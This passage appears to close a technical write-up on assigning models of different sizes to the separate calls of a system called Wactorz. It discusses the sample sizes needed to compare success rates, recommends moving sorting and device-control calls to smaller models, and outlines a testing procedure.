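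Twenty requests are also too few to settle the choice. A result of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 51% to 91%, so the tie between the first two configurations could hide a large difference in either direction. Distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 60% one would take about 150 requests per configuration, or somewhat fewer if both receive the same requests.

For Wactorz, the evidence supports moving the two sorting calls to a small model, and probably device control to a mid-sized one, while leaving code with a frontier model. The evidence on planning is unclear, since Gemma scored slightly higher than Sonnet when planning was tested alone, but the live tests never moved planning without also moving code. A developer with a different system can use the same procedure. Testing single calls, with the same cases for both models, is an easy way to rule out unsuitable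 models. Multiplying the accuracies along each route then gives a first estimate of accuracy on whole requests, and running the complete system shows whether errors spread or get corrected along the way. The assignment of models to calls needs retesting whenever the prompts or models change.
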